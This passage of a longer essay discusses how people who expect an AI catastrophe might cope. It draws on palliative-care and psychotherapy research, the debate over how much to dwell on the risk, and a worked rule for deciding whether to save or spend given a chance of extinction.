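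The idea of AI successors also makes it harder to tell who opposes extinction. Torres points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also count nonbiological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under such definitions, AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Two people who say they want humanity to survive may therefore want opposite things, and the broader definition will not comfort a parent who is afraid for a child.

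### Which pursuits keep their worth

A person can judge whether something is still worth doing by asking who will benefit from it and when. The table applies these questions to a future in which everyone dies within a few years.

| Pursuit | What happens to its worth |
|---|---|
| Relieving pain or comforting a friend | Keeps it all, because the benefit comes at once |
| Meals, music, walks and games | Keep it for anyone who can still enjoy them |
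| Learning physics out of curiosity | Keeps most of it, though there is less time to enjoy what one learns |
| Teaching a child | Keeps what the child enjoys now but loses the preparation for adult life |
| Writing a novel | Keeps the satisfaction of writing and the present readers, but loses later ones |
| Slow medical research, a building meant to last 200 years or keeping a tradition alive | Lose most of it |
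| Trying to prevent the catastrophe | Has even more worth if it can still succeed, because other long-term work depends on it |

Friendship belongs near the top, but Scheffler notes that friends usually have something to talk about besides each other, such as their work or a garden, and that the friendship might suffer if they lost interest in all of that. Two friends who expect an AI catastrophe may therefore do better to keep rehearsing a play together than to meet only to discuss the end of the world.

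It is similarly unclear whether people would still enjoy games if they expected humanity to go extinct. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game, so extinction cannot make it matter less. But Scheffler thinks people play partly to escape from things that are really important. If little else seemed important, they might stop enjoying the escape, or they might cling to it.

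Few people will need to give up their occupation entirely for this reason, because most work has some value now. A carpenter can take as much care over a table that a family will use this winter as over a staircase for their great-grandchildren. A doctor who divides her week between patients and long-term research could reasonably spend one more day a week with patients if she became convinced that everyone would die within five years, though she would regret the change if she turned out to be wrong.

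A patient with six months to live may take great comfort in planting an oak that children will climb in thirty years. A man who sees an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone before then has less reason to expect that those children will exist. By his own estimate, there is still a one in five chance that children will be there to climb his oak, and he can enjoy planting it with his daughter today.

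## Hearing the truth, keeping hope and accepting fear

Doctors and therapists have methods for giving patients bad news, supporting their hopes and helping them live with fear. Researchers have tested most of these on people with advanced cancer. Some methods should help anyone who expects to die early, but others depend on survival statistics, a doctor who provides the treatment, or a family that will live on.

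### Asking before telling

Doctors who use a routine called "ask, tell, ask" begin by asking what the patient already understands and how much more she wants to know. One patient may want every number, while another may prefer the doctor to speak to her husband. The doctor then gives her a few facts in plain words and asks her to explain what she has understood. The American College of Physicians' *Talking with Your Doctor About End-of-Life Care* suggests that patients prepare for such a conversation by thinking about the best and worst things that might happen, what they are afraid of and what matters most to them.

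Most patients want to know their prognosis, and honest answers don't seem to harm them. In a 2015 study in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, Andrea Enzinger and colleagues interviewed 590 people with advanced cancer. Of these, 71% wanted to be told their life expectancy, but only 18% remembered a doctor giving them an estimate. Those who remembered one had more realistic expectations and were no sadder or more anxious than the others. Doctors may have been more open with patients they thought could bear it, so the study doesn't prove that the truth is harmless for everyone.

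Friends and family can use the same routine. If a man mentions a frightening headline about AI, his sister can ask what he has heard and whether he wants to talk about the odds before she tells him her p(doom) is 80%.

Letting people decide whether to hear bad news works less well for public warnings. A patient's choice not to hear her prognosis mainly affects her and her family. But if most voters would rather not hear about AI risk, politicians have little reason to act on it. Campaigners therefore have grounds to tell people who haven't asked, even though a considerate doctor would avoid doing that.

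### Three cases in place of one number

Doctors can answer "How long have I got?" with three cases instead of a single date. In 2011, the Australian oncologist Belinda Kiely and colleagues studied trials of chemotherapy for breast cancer that had spread, and found that simple multiples of the median survival described the range of survival times quite well. About 10% of patients died within a quarter of the median time, half lived between half and twice the median, and about 10% lived at least three times as long as the median.

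If median survival is 12 months, a doctor can ask a patient to imagine 100 people with her illness. About 10 would die within three months, about 50 would live for between six months and two years, and about 10 would live for three years or more. Giving these ranges addresses Gould's complaint that patients hear a median as a deadline. Kiely's team later surveyed people with experience of cancer, and more of them thought the three ranges would be helpful and give hope than thought the same of a median alone.

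Nobody can calculate the three cases for AI, because there is no survival curve to work from. For someone who fears AI, the cases are also different futures, whereas for the breast cancer patient they are different lengths of the same illness. Suppose a woman sees a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years, and otherwise expects to live another 45. Her average is 25 years, which matches neither future.

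She can still describe the cases in words. In the best one, developers learn to control very capable AI and she lives to an ordinary old age, or longer. In the worst, everyone dies within a few years. Other futures fall between these, with serious accidents, lost jobs and long political fights. She shouldn't call any of these "typical", since experts don't agree on which is likely. But someone who has imagined the worst case every night for months may never have pictured ordinary life in the best one, and picturing that is as honest as imagining the worst.

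### Hoping and preparing at once

Doctors often feel they must choose between encouraging a patient and talking about death. *Hope for the Best, and Prepare for the Worst* (Back, Arnold and Quill, 2003) recommends doing both. Its example is Mr J., a 40-year-old father of two whose lung cancer has spread despite two kinds of chemotherapy. He begs his doctor not to give up on him. She knows that a third attempt at treatment rarely helps, but she mentions an experimental one because she is afraid of destroying his hope.

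Back and colleagues advise a doctor to ask her patient what he is hoping for and to say that she hopes for it too. She can then ask whether he also wants to discuss what they should do if the treatment fails. If he thinks this means she is giving up, she can explain that she says the same to all her seriously ill patients and that it helps her look after him whatever happens. If he still resists, she can ask what makes the subject so hard. He may say, for example, that he is worried his wife won't be able to cope, and they can then work on that. They can return to the rest at later visits. If he makes sensible plans but doesn't want to talk about dying at length, she should respect that.

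Other patients prepare for the worst and forget to hope. Back and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman with breast cancer that has spread to her bones, who is so afraid of dying in pain that she is stockpiling painkillers. Her doctor can promise good pain control and tell her that a drug may hold the cancer back for many months. She can reasonably hope to be there when her first grandchild is born in three months.

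People who expect an AI catastrophe are often more like this woman than like Mr J. Ruby puts the chance of survival at 5–10%, and he can hope for it without claiming it is likely. Smaller hopes, such as a good summer with his daughter, are easier to meet.

The advice on preparing is less useful to people who expect an AI catastrophe. Mr J. can make a living will, choose someone to speak for him and put his finances in order, but most of these steps are meant for someone who will die of an illness and leave a family behind.

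Back and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that no study had tested whether this way of talking improved patients' symptoms, quality of life or survival. They also warned that some patients cannot bear to hold both thoughts, and that people in some cultures consider open talk of death cruel. Their method is based mainly on clinical experience and descriptions of how patients think.

### Comfort alongside treatment

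The best-known evidence that comfort and treatment can go together comes from a trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010), in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, enrolled 151 patients within eight weeks of their diagnosis. All received the usual cancer treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to see a palliative care doctor or nurse as well, within three weeks and then at least monthly until they died. These visits covered symptoms, mood, what the patient wanted from treatment and upcoming decisions. The other 74 saw the palliative care team only if they, their family or their oncologist asked.

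| Result | Cancer treatment alone | Cancer treatment and early palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of life after 12 weeks (0–136, higher is better) | 91.5 | 98.0 |
| Patients with symptoms of depression after 12 weeks | 38% | 16% |
| Patients with symptoms of anxiety after 12 weeks | 30% | 25% |
| Patients who had aggressive care near the end of life, among those who died | 54% | 33% |
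| Median survival | 8.9 months | 11.6 months |

The researchers called care aggressive if a patient had chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, entered hospice only in the last three days, or never entered hospice. Antidepressants don't explain the difference in depression, since about 18% of patients in each group received a new prescription for them. The difference in anxiety was small enough to be due to chance. This matters for people who fear AI, because many of them complain mainly of anxiety.

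The trial became famous for its finding of longer survival, but that finding calls for caution. Land (2011) noted that the study was not designed to measure survival, or large enough to do so. Patients and staff also knew who was getting the extra care, and the other group did not get a similar amount of attention, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing a sympathetic person every month.

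Later trials mostly support the improvement in quality of life, though it is usually modest. Cochrane's *Early palliative care for adults with advanced cancer*, a 2017 review of seven trials with 1,614 patients, found small improvements in quality of life and symptoms. The effects on depression and survival were uncertain. Creangă-Murariu, Froicu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 trials in *Timing Matters* and judged that patients clearly benefited in 32. *Early Integrated Palliative Care in Patients With Advanced Cancer* reports mixed results from 144 patients. Quality of life was better with early palliative care than in the comparison group after 18 months, but not after 12 or 24.

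The evidence on survival is mixed. In the ENABLE III trial, some patients began palliative care within 30 to 60 days of diagnosis and others at least three months after diagnosis. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* reports that 63% of the early group were alive after a year, compared with 48% of the later group. But Creangă-Murariu and colleagues report that the difference in median survival was not statistically significant.

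*The context, components and mechanisms of action*, a September 2026 review by Gafer, Maddocks and colleagues, found the same weaknesses in much of this research. In 36 of the 46 papers it covered, patients or staff knew who was receiving the extra care. Only seven studies followed patients for more than a year.

At minimum, the trials show that patients can receive palliative care early without giving up treatment or dying sooner. Temel's two groups had similar cancer treatments at the start. According to *Integration of Specialized Palliative Care with Oncological Treatment*, the patients with palliative care had half the odds of receiving intravenous chemotherapy in their last two months of life. The extra visits may have helped them stop a treatment that was no longer doing them much good.

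Some people who work on AI risk feel that resting or seeing a therapist would be a kind of desertion, and the cancer trials give them a reason to reconsider. However, doctors and nurses do most of the work of treating a cancer, so a patient can receive palliative care without having less chemotherapy. A campaigner who takes Saturday off does less campaigning that week. She gets more done overall only if rest lets her keep going for years or think more clearly, and the trials did not test this.

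Support can also come from someone far away. *Highlights of ASCO 2024* describes a trial of 1,250 patients with advanced lung cancer in which palliative care by video worked as well as in-person visits. That is encouraging for people whose neighbours and local therapists know nothing about AI.

### Living while expecting to die

A dying woman may plan a holiday one day and choose her funeral music the next. The psychiatrist Avery Weisman used the term "middle knowledge" for the way patients move back and forth between going on with life and preparing for death. Some therapists now speak of "double awareness", the ability to stay engaged with life while knowing that death is close. According to The ASCO Post's *Navigating Difficult Waters*, patients can be fully aware that they are dying and still have a strong will to live and very intense sensory experiences.

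*Application of a revised model for coping with advanced cancer* gives examples from interviews with people who had lung cancer. Many had thought about their wills and who should have the family heirlooms, and also meant to make the most of every day. One woman in her seventies, who disliked the word "battle", had set herself a series of tasks around the house and felt good each time she finished one.

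Gary Rodin and colleagues in Toronto developed a short therapy called Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM), which may help patients reach this state. *"Double awareness" in psychotherapy for patients living with advanced cancer* sets out a model of how it might do so. A therapist sees the patient a few times over several months, sometimes with the patient's partner present. They talk about four subjects: symptoms and dealings with doctors, changes in the patient's sense of self and close relationships, what gives life meaning, and hopes and fears about the future, including death.

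In a 2018 trial in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, Rodin and colleagues compared CALM with usual care for people with advanced cancer. Patients who had CALM were slightly less depressed after three and six months and felt better prepared for the end of life. *Psychotherapeutic Approach for Advanced Illness* says that CALM can prevent depression as well as relieve it. But in 2020, Anja Mehnert and colleagues in Germany found that patients did about equally well with CALM or ordinary supportive counselling. Having a skilled person willing to talk about death may matter more than the particular method.

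Double awareness is also a good description of people who fear AI, since they have to buy groceries and answer emails while expecting to die. It is harder for them in one respect, because a patient's tiredness and pain confirm her prognosis, while a healthy person has no symptoms to confirm the forecast and can feel foolish for believing it or guilty for forgetting it. But a real chance of a long life makes planning easier, and she may get to take the holiday she plans for five years from now. A therapist could discuss all of CALM's subjects with her except symptoms and doctors.

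### Accepting fear without accepting the outcome

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) teaches people to stop fighting painful thoughts and feelings, and to do what they value while the feelings are there. In a common exercise, people imagine placing each thought on a leaf and watching it float down a stream. A man who thinks "We are all going to die" practises noticing that he is having this thought, and he can read his son a story without first deciding whether it is true.

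This makes ACT attractive for dying patients, whose worst fears are often accurate. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) often asks people to check whether a fear is exaggerated. In a trial with 230 people who had advanced cancer and depression, Marc Serfaty and colleagues found that adding CBT did not help.

There is only limited evidence that ACT does better. Ann Rost and colleagues (2012) gave 47 women with late-stage ovarian cancer either ACT or a treatment based on CBT, and those who had ACT improved more in mood and quality of life. In 2019, Serfaty's team compared ACT with supportive conversations for 42 patients and found no clear difference after three months. Both trials were small, and the second mainly tested whether a larger trial would be practical.

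The case for CBT is stronger with AI than with terminal cancer, because a fear of AI may be exaggerated. Someone who came to believe catastrophe was 90% likely after a frightening week online could gain a lot from going through the evidence with a calm friend. ACT, however, can help before anyone has settled the forecast.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes Ruby's own version of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) and related therapies. He calls fighting an unpleasant emotion "Struggling" and making room for it "Acceptance", and he has a reminder to accept such emotions tattooed on his wrist. He finds that fear of doom is more likely to fade into the background when he lets it be. If he becomes desperate to escape a feeling, he may act quickly but badly, so he tries to pause before responding.

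His acceptance covers only feelings. He says the two legitimate ways to change an emotion are to make one's beliefs truer or to change the reality that caused it. He also warns against treating a strong emotion as proof. His example is a man furious with a colleague for stealing his lunch from the office fridge. The man may have the wrong culprit, or he may be right, but the colleague is 80 and has dementia, and anger will not help. Likewise, a person's terror of AI does not make the forecast more accurate.

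Ruby's claim that people can tolerate almost every emotion is useful for ordinary dread, but someone who has stopped eating or is thinking about suicide needs professional help instead. He partly acknowledges this. He thinks some depression is normal for people who expect doom, and he tells those who can't think about anything else that they probably have a mental health problem as well as a real worry.

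A woman with a curable cancer can accept her fear and still start chemotherapy in the hope of changing the outcome. Accepting the outcome would mean no longer trying to change it. Medicare requires something close to this of hospice patients, who must give up treatment aimed at cure.

That exchange is often reasonable for a patient. The treatment may be making her sick, so she may feel better soon after she stops. Her doctors have good reason to think it no longer works. She also decides only for herself, and she can change her mind.

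A dying patient's reasons for stopping treatment don't apply to AI catastrophe. Most people who fear a catastrophe are doing little to prevent it, so they have no exhausting treatment to give up. Nobody can choose hospice for billions of other people. There is also reason to think action can still help. An exhausted campaigner may stop for her own sake, as anyone may leave a job that is making them ill, and she doesn't have to persuade herself that humanity is doomed to justify it.

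### The five stages

Many people associate accepting death with the five stages that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in *On Death and Dying* (1969): denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. She based them on interviews with dying patients, but she did not follow a large group of patients over time to see whether they went through the stages in order. Her book persuaded many doctors to listen to the dying. But Back and colleagues write that most patients do not go through the stages in order, and that many waver between living and preparing to die.

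*What matters to patients with cancer receiving home care* shows how differently the patients interviewed responded after curative treatment had ended. Eric said he had accepted the situation, and some others had arranged their own funerals. Peter preferred to live in the present and saw no need to "dig into it". A cancer coordinator had encouraged Anna to accept what was happening, but she said she hadn't reached that point, and nothing in the research suggests that she had to.

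Some people apply the stages to grief after a death, where the evidence is only a little better. In a 2007 study in *JAMA*, Paul Maciejewski and colleagues followed 233 bereaved people for two years. On average, disbelief, yearning, anger and depression peaked in roughly the order a stage theory predicts. But acceptance was the strongest response from the beginning, and averages can't show that each person went through the same sequence.

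Applying the stages to AI can do harm. Someone who is sure of doom can dismiss every sceptic as in denial and every campaigner as bargaining, and regard giving up as the mature final stage. But a person who puts the risk at 1% may have weighed the arguments differently. The theory also treats anger as something to get through, yet anger drove ACT UP. And no fixed series of stages describes how people respond to a forecast that keeps changing. News of a pause in training can bring hope in August, and news of another escape can bring back fear in September.

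### How much to look

People who agree about the danger still disagree about how much attention to give it. Ruby calls himself a "Looker", someone who looks at the doom, and says nearly everyone on Earth spends much too little time doing so. Since he expects to misjudge the right amount, he would rather err by looking too much, even if this hurts him a little.

The mother who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about her husband and son takes almost the opposite view. She wants to understand how the future might go and how likely each path is, and she reads detailed forecasts, although one left her in tears. But she is wary of dwelling on her feelings. She suspects that she could not come to terms with her son's death by facing it, and that trying might break her. She compares the danger to the sun, whose brightness people can measure with instruments without going blind.

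Ruby's view is closer to hers than it seems, because both want to hold accurate beliefs and act on them. He objects to people who believe in doom and never think about it, but she does think about it. He assumes that looking away leads people to neglect the problem, but her example shows that someone can avoid the grief and still follow the evidence.

Palliative care teams would generally let her choose whether to picture her son's death. A doctor who respects Mr J.'s wish not to talk at length about dying wouldn't insist on it. But patients who never think about dying may leave decisions too late. In *The Facilitating Role of Chemotherapy in the Palliative Phase of Cancer*, some patients tried to keep the cancer as far from their minds as possible and did not discuss the last stage of life. Patients who knew that the disease would kill them thought more about what treatment was for. One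 wanted to decide personally when treatment had become too gruelling to continue.

A commenter on Ruby's guide made a different criticism, that it sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have distressing thoughts they cannot shake off and repeat actions to relieve the distress. The actions can be mental, such as going over the same argument again. The commenter thought Ruby was explaining doom to himself in slightly different ways, hoping one more insight would change how he felt. A person who thinks everyone else is too complacent might feel morally obliged to keep believing in doom for as many hours a day as possible.

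The commenter recommended exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for OCD. For example, a man who washes his hands fifty times a day touches a door handle and then doesn't wash. His anxiety rises, and he learns that he can bear it without washing. In a 2005 trial with 122 adults, Edna Foa and colleagues found that 62% of patients improved substantially with this treatment, compared with 8% of those who took a placebo.

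Ruby recommends the same treatment to people who think about nothing but doom, but he would expose them to their painful feelings about doom and to whatever triggers those feelings. The commenter suggested that Ruby spend a few minutes privately making the best case that the risk is close to zero and that he had been mistaken. A therapist might start with an easier fear, such as spiders, so that the person could learn the skill first.

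The right exposure depends on what the person is avoiding. Someone who avoids every headline might practise reading one. Someone who reads about AI until three in the morning, looking for a post that will settle the matter, might read one article and leave the next unread. The commenter's exercise makes sense for a person who feels guilty whenever they are hopeful. It is also a reasonable test of an argument, since anyone who can't state the other side's best case has probably not understood it.

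People with OCD usually fear something unlikely, or something their rituals do not prevent. The danger from AI may be real, but reading another article doesn't reduce it. If months of reading haven't changed any of a person's estimates or decisions, the reading has probably become a ritual.

Research on people who have finished cancer treatment may be a closer guide than research on OCD, because these people feel well but face a real and uncertain threat. In a 2017 trial called ConquerFear, Phyllis Butow and colleagues studied 222 survivors who were badly troubled by the fear that their cancer would return. Therapists taught one group to direct their attention, worry less about worrying, check for symptoms only as often as is sensible and set goals based on their values. The other group learned to relax. Both groups became less afraid without having to be told that their cancer would not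 return. Fear fell further in the first group and was still lower than in the second six months later.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects many pieces of advice, including a controversial essay in which the writer Valentine argued that much discussion of AI risk on LessWrong is an addictive way of covering emotional pain with intense thought. He wrote that if your body is preparing for an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing reality accurately.

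Valentine is right that panic is poorly suited to a danger that may take years to arrive. It helps someone run from a fire but makes it harder to write a careful letter to a politician. He can't know, though, why most people on a forum are worried, and even someone who began reading to escape an unhappy marriage may have found a real problem. Scammell and DivineMango tell readers that brains differ and that an approach that helps one person may be bad for another.

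The commenter who recommended exposure therapy keeps a short list of things to care about, with work first, family second and doom third, and doesn't let that order change. The commenter admits that Ruby might call this compartmentalising, but a person who spends two fixed hours a week on the danger may do more about it than one who worries all day.

### What therapists are hearing

By 2026, some therapists were regularly hearing about AI from their clients. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who both treat anxiety, say that more of their clients are anxious about AI. The report cites a survey in which 55% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 29% in 2022. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in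 Silicon Valley, who told The New York Times that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Clients who don't work in technology also bring up AI.

Many of these clients fear something other than extinction. Justin Matthews thinks much of the anxiety comes from uncertainty about jobs, and others mention privacy or the environment. So when a client says they are "worried about AI", a therapist has to ask what about it worries them. Helping a designer who may lose her job is a different task from helping a father who thinks his children will be killed.

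The Matthewses advise people to limit how much they read about AI, and to read out of interest rather than to soothe a worry. They also suggest that people put their time and energy into things they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". For moments of panic, they recommend naming five things one can see, four one can feel, three one can hear, two one can smell and one that one can taste.

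Most of this is sensible whatever the forecast. The advice to wait for undeniable information is harder to defend, because people who expect an AI catastrophe think such information may come too late. The Week passes on a suggestion that suits them better, to do what they can in their own lives or in public life. But it also quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who compares the distress to depression over climate change. People sense that something is badly wrong and feel that any action would be futile.

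In *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?*, Kellis (2025) says that the psychological effects of thinking about extinction have received far less attention than climate anxiety or fear during the pandemic. Kellis wants medicine to create a specialty for preventing extinction. Its doctors could help people judge whether a threat is credible, and psychiatry or palliative care might help patients who are harmed by thinking about extinction too much.

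None of the trials described here enrolled people because they were distressed about AI, so their results might not carry over to people who are. Temel's patients were 65 on average, and many died within months. Their symptoms gave the palliative care team practical problems to solve, and relieving pain or breathlessness can itself improve a person's mood. A healthy 28-year-old who can't sleep after reading an AI forecast has no such symptoms to treat. She may face the same fear for decades, with fresh news every week, and her friends may think the fear is absurd.

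Researchers could run a trial with, say, 200 people like her who lose sleep over AI, randomly assigning them to a therapy like ConquerFear, the same number of supportive conversations, or a waiting list. They should ask about anxiety and sleep, ask for each person's p(doom) before and after, and record whether people still write to politicians, give money or work on the problem six months later. If a therapy made people calmer only by making them stop caring, or by talking them out of a belief without new evidence, Ruby would be right to refuse it.

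## Money, children and other long-term plans

A woman whose doctors give her six months to live can stop paying into her pension, leave her job and fly out to see her brother, and few people would question it. A healthy person who expects an AI catastrophe may want to do the same, but if the forecast is wrong, that person could live with the consequences for fifty years.

### How a shorter future changes what people want

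Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford University, argues that people choose their goals partly by how much time they think they have left. Under her socioemotional selectivity theory, people who expect a long future explore, meet strangers and learn things that may be useful later, while those who expect a short one turn to close relationships and whatever feels meaningful now. She developed the theory to explain why older people tend to prefer familiar company, and thinks the cause is their shorter future more than their age. Before effective treatments existed, young men with HIV saw their social world much as very old people do.

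In her usual test, people imagine having half an hour free and choose to spend it with a close relative, a recent acquaintance they have a lot in common with, or the author of a book they have read. Older people mostly choose the relative, while young people spread their choices more evenly.

Helene Fung and Carstensen found that a threat to many people at once can have the same effect as a personal one. In a 2006 paper in *Social Cognition*, they compared the choices of younger and older people around the September 11 attacks and during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong. Shortly after the attacks, and during the epidemic, young people's choices resembled those of older people. SARS killed 299 people in Hong Kong, or about one resident in 22,000. The young people had no reason to think they would probably die, so they were responding to a reminder that life is fragile.

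Jiang and Carstensen repeated the test in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* (2023), with four separate samples of American adults, 1,848 people in all. They surveyed two samples early in the pandemic and two after vaccines arrived. The table shows the share who chose the relative.

| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
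| May 2020 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age differences were statistically significant only in 2021. Jiang and Carstensen conclude that young people's priorities changed while the threat lasted and changed back once they could expect a long future again. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was already 11 percentage points in April 2020, in the smallest of the four samples, and 15 points in March 2021. People in lockdown may also have chosen a relative because they could not visit one.

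Expecting a shorter future does not reliably make people happier. For *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated With Lower Emotional Well-Being* (2022), Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen surveyed 1,101 Americans early in the pandemic. Contrary to their hypothesis, people who saw less time ahead felt worse at every age. In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (2022), Chu and Carstensen acknowledge that several other studies found similar results. People who are ill or depressed may expect less time, so the link does not prove that expecting less time causes unhappiness.

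Given these studies, it is unsurprising that people who fear AI want to spend more time with their families. But the question was about half an hour of free time, and someone who spends that with a sister loses almost nothing if the catastrophe never happens. A change of mood that may pass within a year is a much weaker reason to give up a pension or a degree.

### People who have already changed their plans

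Some prominent people have stopped saving. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told an *Atlantic* podcast that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*). Soares thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity within ten years, but does not think this is inevitable and says he is doing all he can to stop it.

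In 2025 the journalist Rob Price interviewed people who had changed how they save for a Business Insider article, which *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) republished in Chinese. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28, and planned to have less money each year than the year before. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had also stopped, because he found it hard to imagine leaving his money in an account until he was 60, when he expected the world to be so different. Aella, a sex researcher and sex worker in the San Francisco Bay Area, was gradually spending her savings. She also exercised less, had tried hard drugs she would otherwise have avoided, and took more sleeping pills despite worrying that they might cause dementia.

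An AI researcher whom Price called Henry put the chance of an existential threat within a few years at about 50%. He had sworn off romantic relationships to concentrate on his work, and gave a third of his income to AI safety groups. *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, Briefly's summary of the article, adds that he was building a shelter against engineered diseases from a pressurised tent and air filters for less than $10,000. The philosopher David Thorstad responded to the same uncertainty in the opposite way, by starting to save more.

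Most of these people are a poor model for anyone on an ordinary salary. Kokotajlo has a considerable sum from his OpenAI shares, and a researcher at a leading AI company can rebuild a pension in a few good years. A 45-year-old teacher who stopped saving would find it much harder to catch up.

### The case for a normal life

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone if companies build it soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he still tells readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living". He argues that an ordinary future might happen, and that people who haven't prepared for one will worry more as it gets closer. Their families also need them to be ready for it. Someone who has left themselves no way back to a normal life will also find it harder to admit a mistake, because the consequences of admitting it will be so much worse.

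His most useful argument is that living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month, but feels empty after perhaps a year. Even people who expect catastrophe within a decade have longer than that. He would act on a few long-held wishes sooner and give fun slightly more weight, but thinks going further has diminishing returns.

Mowshowitz recommends that people save most of what they normally would, partly because money may help them influence events if a chance comes. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 lets the borrower spend more overall only if the world ends before she repays it, and she has to start preparing now to repay it in case the world doesn't end.

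Mowshowitz compares the danger to nuclear war. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to need them. One of them, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled turning down RAND's generous pension plan in his late twenties, and he lived to be 92. Mowshowitz thinks the analysts' fear was perhaps not crazy, given how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to war, but that a risk of this kind should not radically change how most people live.

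Critics often ask why people who predict doom still have pensions. *You can't really bet on doom* notes that emptying a pension would answer them only weakly, since many people are bad at saving anyway. Mowshowitz calls answering such critics a really bad reason to burn a bridge, and he is right. A person who thinks the world may end, but doesn't know when, has good reason to keep doing many normal things.

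### The case for spending sooner

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* begins by telling readers to take the trip to Italy. The guide's reasoning is that the trip is worth more now, because if artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, people will be so much richer by 2040 that the cost of one trip will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. It still tells readers not to max out their credit cards.

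One unconvinced reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* replied that if invested money keeps its value while AI transforms the economy, $1,000 saved today might become $1 million by 2040, and there could be much better things to buy with it. The reader admitted that nobody knows whether money will still be worth anything. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will make saving for retirement unnecessary within a decade or two. The economist Allison Schrager, who is optimistic about AI, replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics.

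The blogger awestover supposed, as an extreme case, that humanity was certain to be extinct by 2030. Accumulating money would become an obviously bad strategy and curing cancer would matter much less, but most of the blogger's other priorities would remain. The resulting list included reducing the risk of extinction, which makes no sense if extinction is certain. Even someone deliberately imagining certain doom can find it hard to stop thinking it might be avoided.

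### A rule for saving

Whether to save money or spend it now depends partly on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a sum is worth 1 to a woman if she spends it now, and *s* if she saves it and the world continues. If everyone dies first, the savings are worth nothing. If the chance of that is *p*, saving is worth (1 − *p*) × *s* on average, which is more than 1 when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. Saving is therefore better when the chance of catastrophe is below 50% if *s* is 2, or below 80% if *s* is 5.

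| Chance of catastrophe before she would use the money | Saving wins if *s* is more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Money that grows by 4% a year above inflation will buy about 3.2 times as much after 30 years. If a dollar's worth of goods will matter to her as much then as it does now, *s* is 3.2 and she should save unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 69%. If she will be much richer by then, and each dollar will matter half as much, *s* falls to 1.6 and the limit to about 38%. If she will otherwise be poor, and each dollar will matter twice as much, *s* rises to about 6.5 and the limit to 85%. The disagreement about Italy is therefore mostly about *s*, and two people with the same p(doom) can both be right to make different choices.

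The same calculation applies to debt. At 20% interest a year, a $1,000 credit card debt grows to about $3,600 in seven years. Borrowing at that rate to spend more now makes sense only if the chance of dying before repaying the debt is above about 72%, and few of the researchers and forecasters who give estimates put the chance that high.

A patient near death is usually far above any of these limits. Someone with widespread pancreatic cancer has about a 3% chance of living five years, so saving money for her own use after that makes sense only if it would be worth about 33 times as much to her then as it is now. But her family can inherit what she saves, which the rule doesn't take into account. If she values a dollar left to her son as much as one she spends on herself, she loses nothing by saving, even if she is certain to die. In an AI catastrophe her son would die too, so inheritance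 gives a person who fears one no reason to save for that outcome, though she usually has a better chance than the patient of living to use her savings herself.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats saving as all or nothing. But the first savings, which pay for food and heating in old age, are worth far more than the last, so *s* falls as savings grow. One way to account for this is to assume that each doubling of a person's spending improves her life by the same amount. Suppose she would normally keep half her money for the second half of her life, and any catastrophe would come at the midpoint. She should then keep about a third if the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and about 9% if it is 90%. Even someone as pessimistic as Ruby should save something.

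*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests an easier method. A person estimates the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before she retires, and saves that percentage of her normal savings. This gives a somewhat lower figure than the calculation above. If the chance is 50%, she saves half the normal amount instead of two-thirds. The method also treats savings as useless if AI makes everyone rich, which the reader who hoped for $1 million disputes.

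Forecasts also change, and a person who saves can still decide to spend later. Suppose a man puts the risk of catastrophe at 80%, and *s* is 4. Under the rule, he should spend, because saving is worth only 0.8. But suppose he expects to know much more in two years. There is a one in four chance that the risk will fall to 20%, and a three in four chance that catastrophe will become certain, though still some way off. If he waits and the risk falls, his savings will be worth 3.2. If catastrophe becomes certain, he can still spend them for about 1. Waiting is therefore worth about 1.55 on average, well above the 1 he would get from spending everything today.

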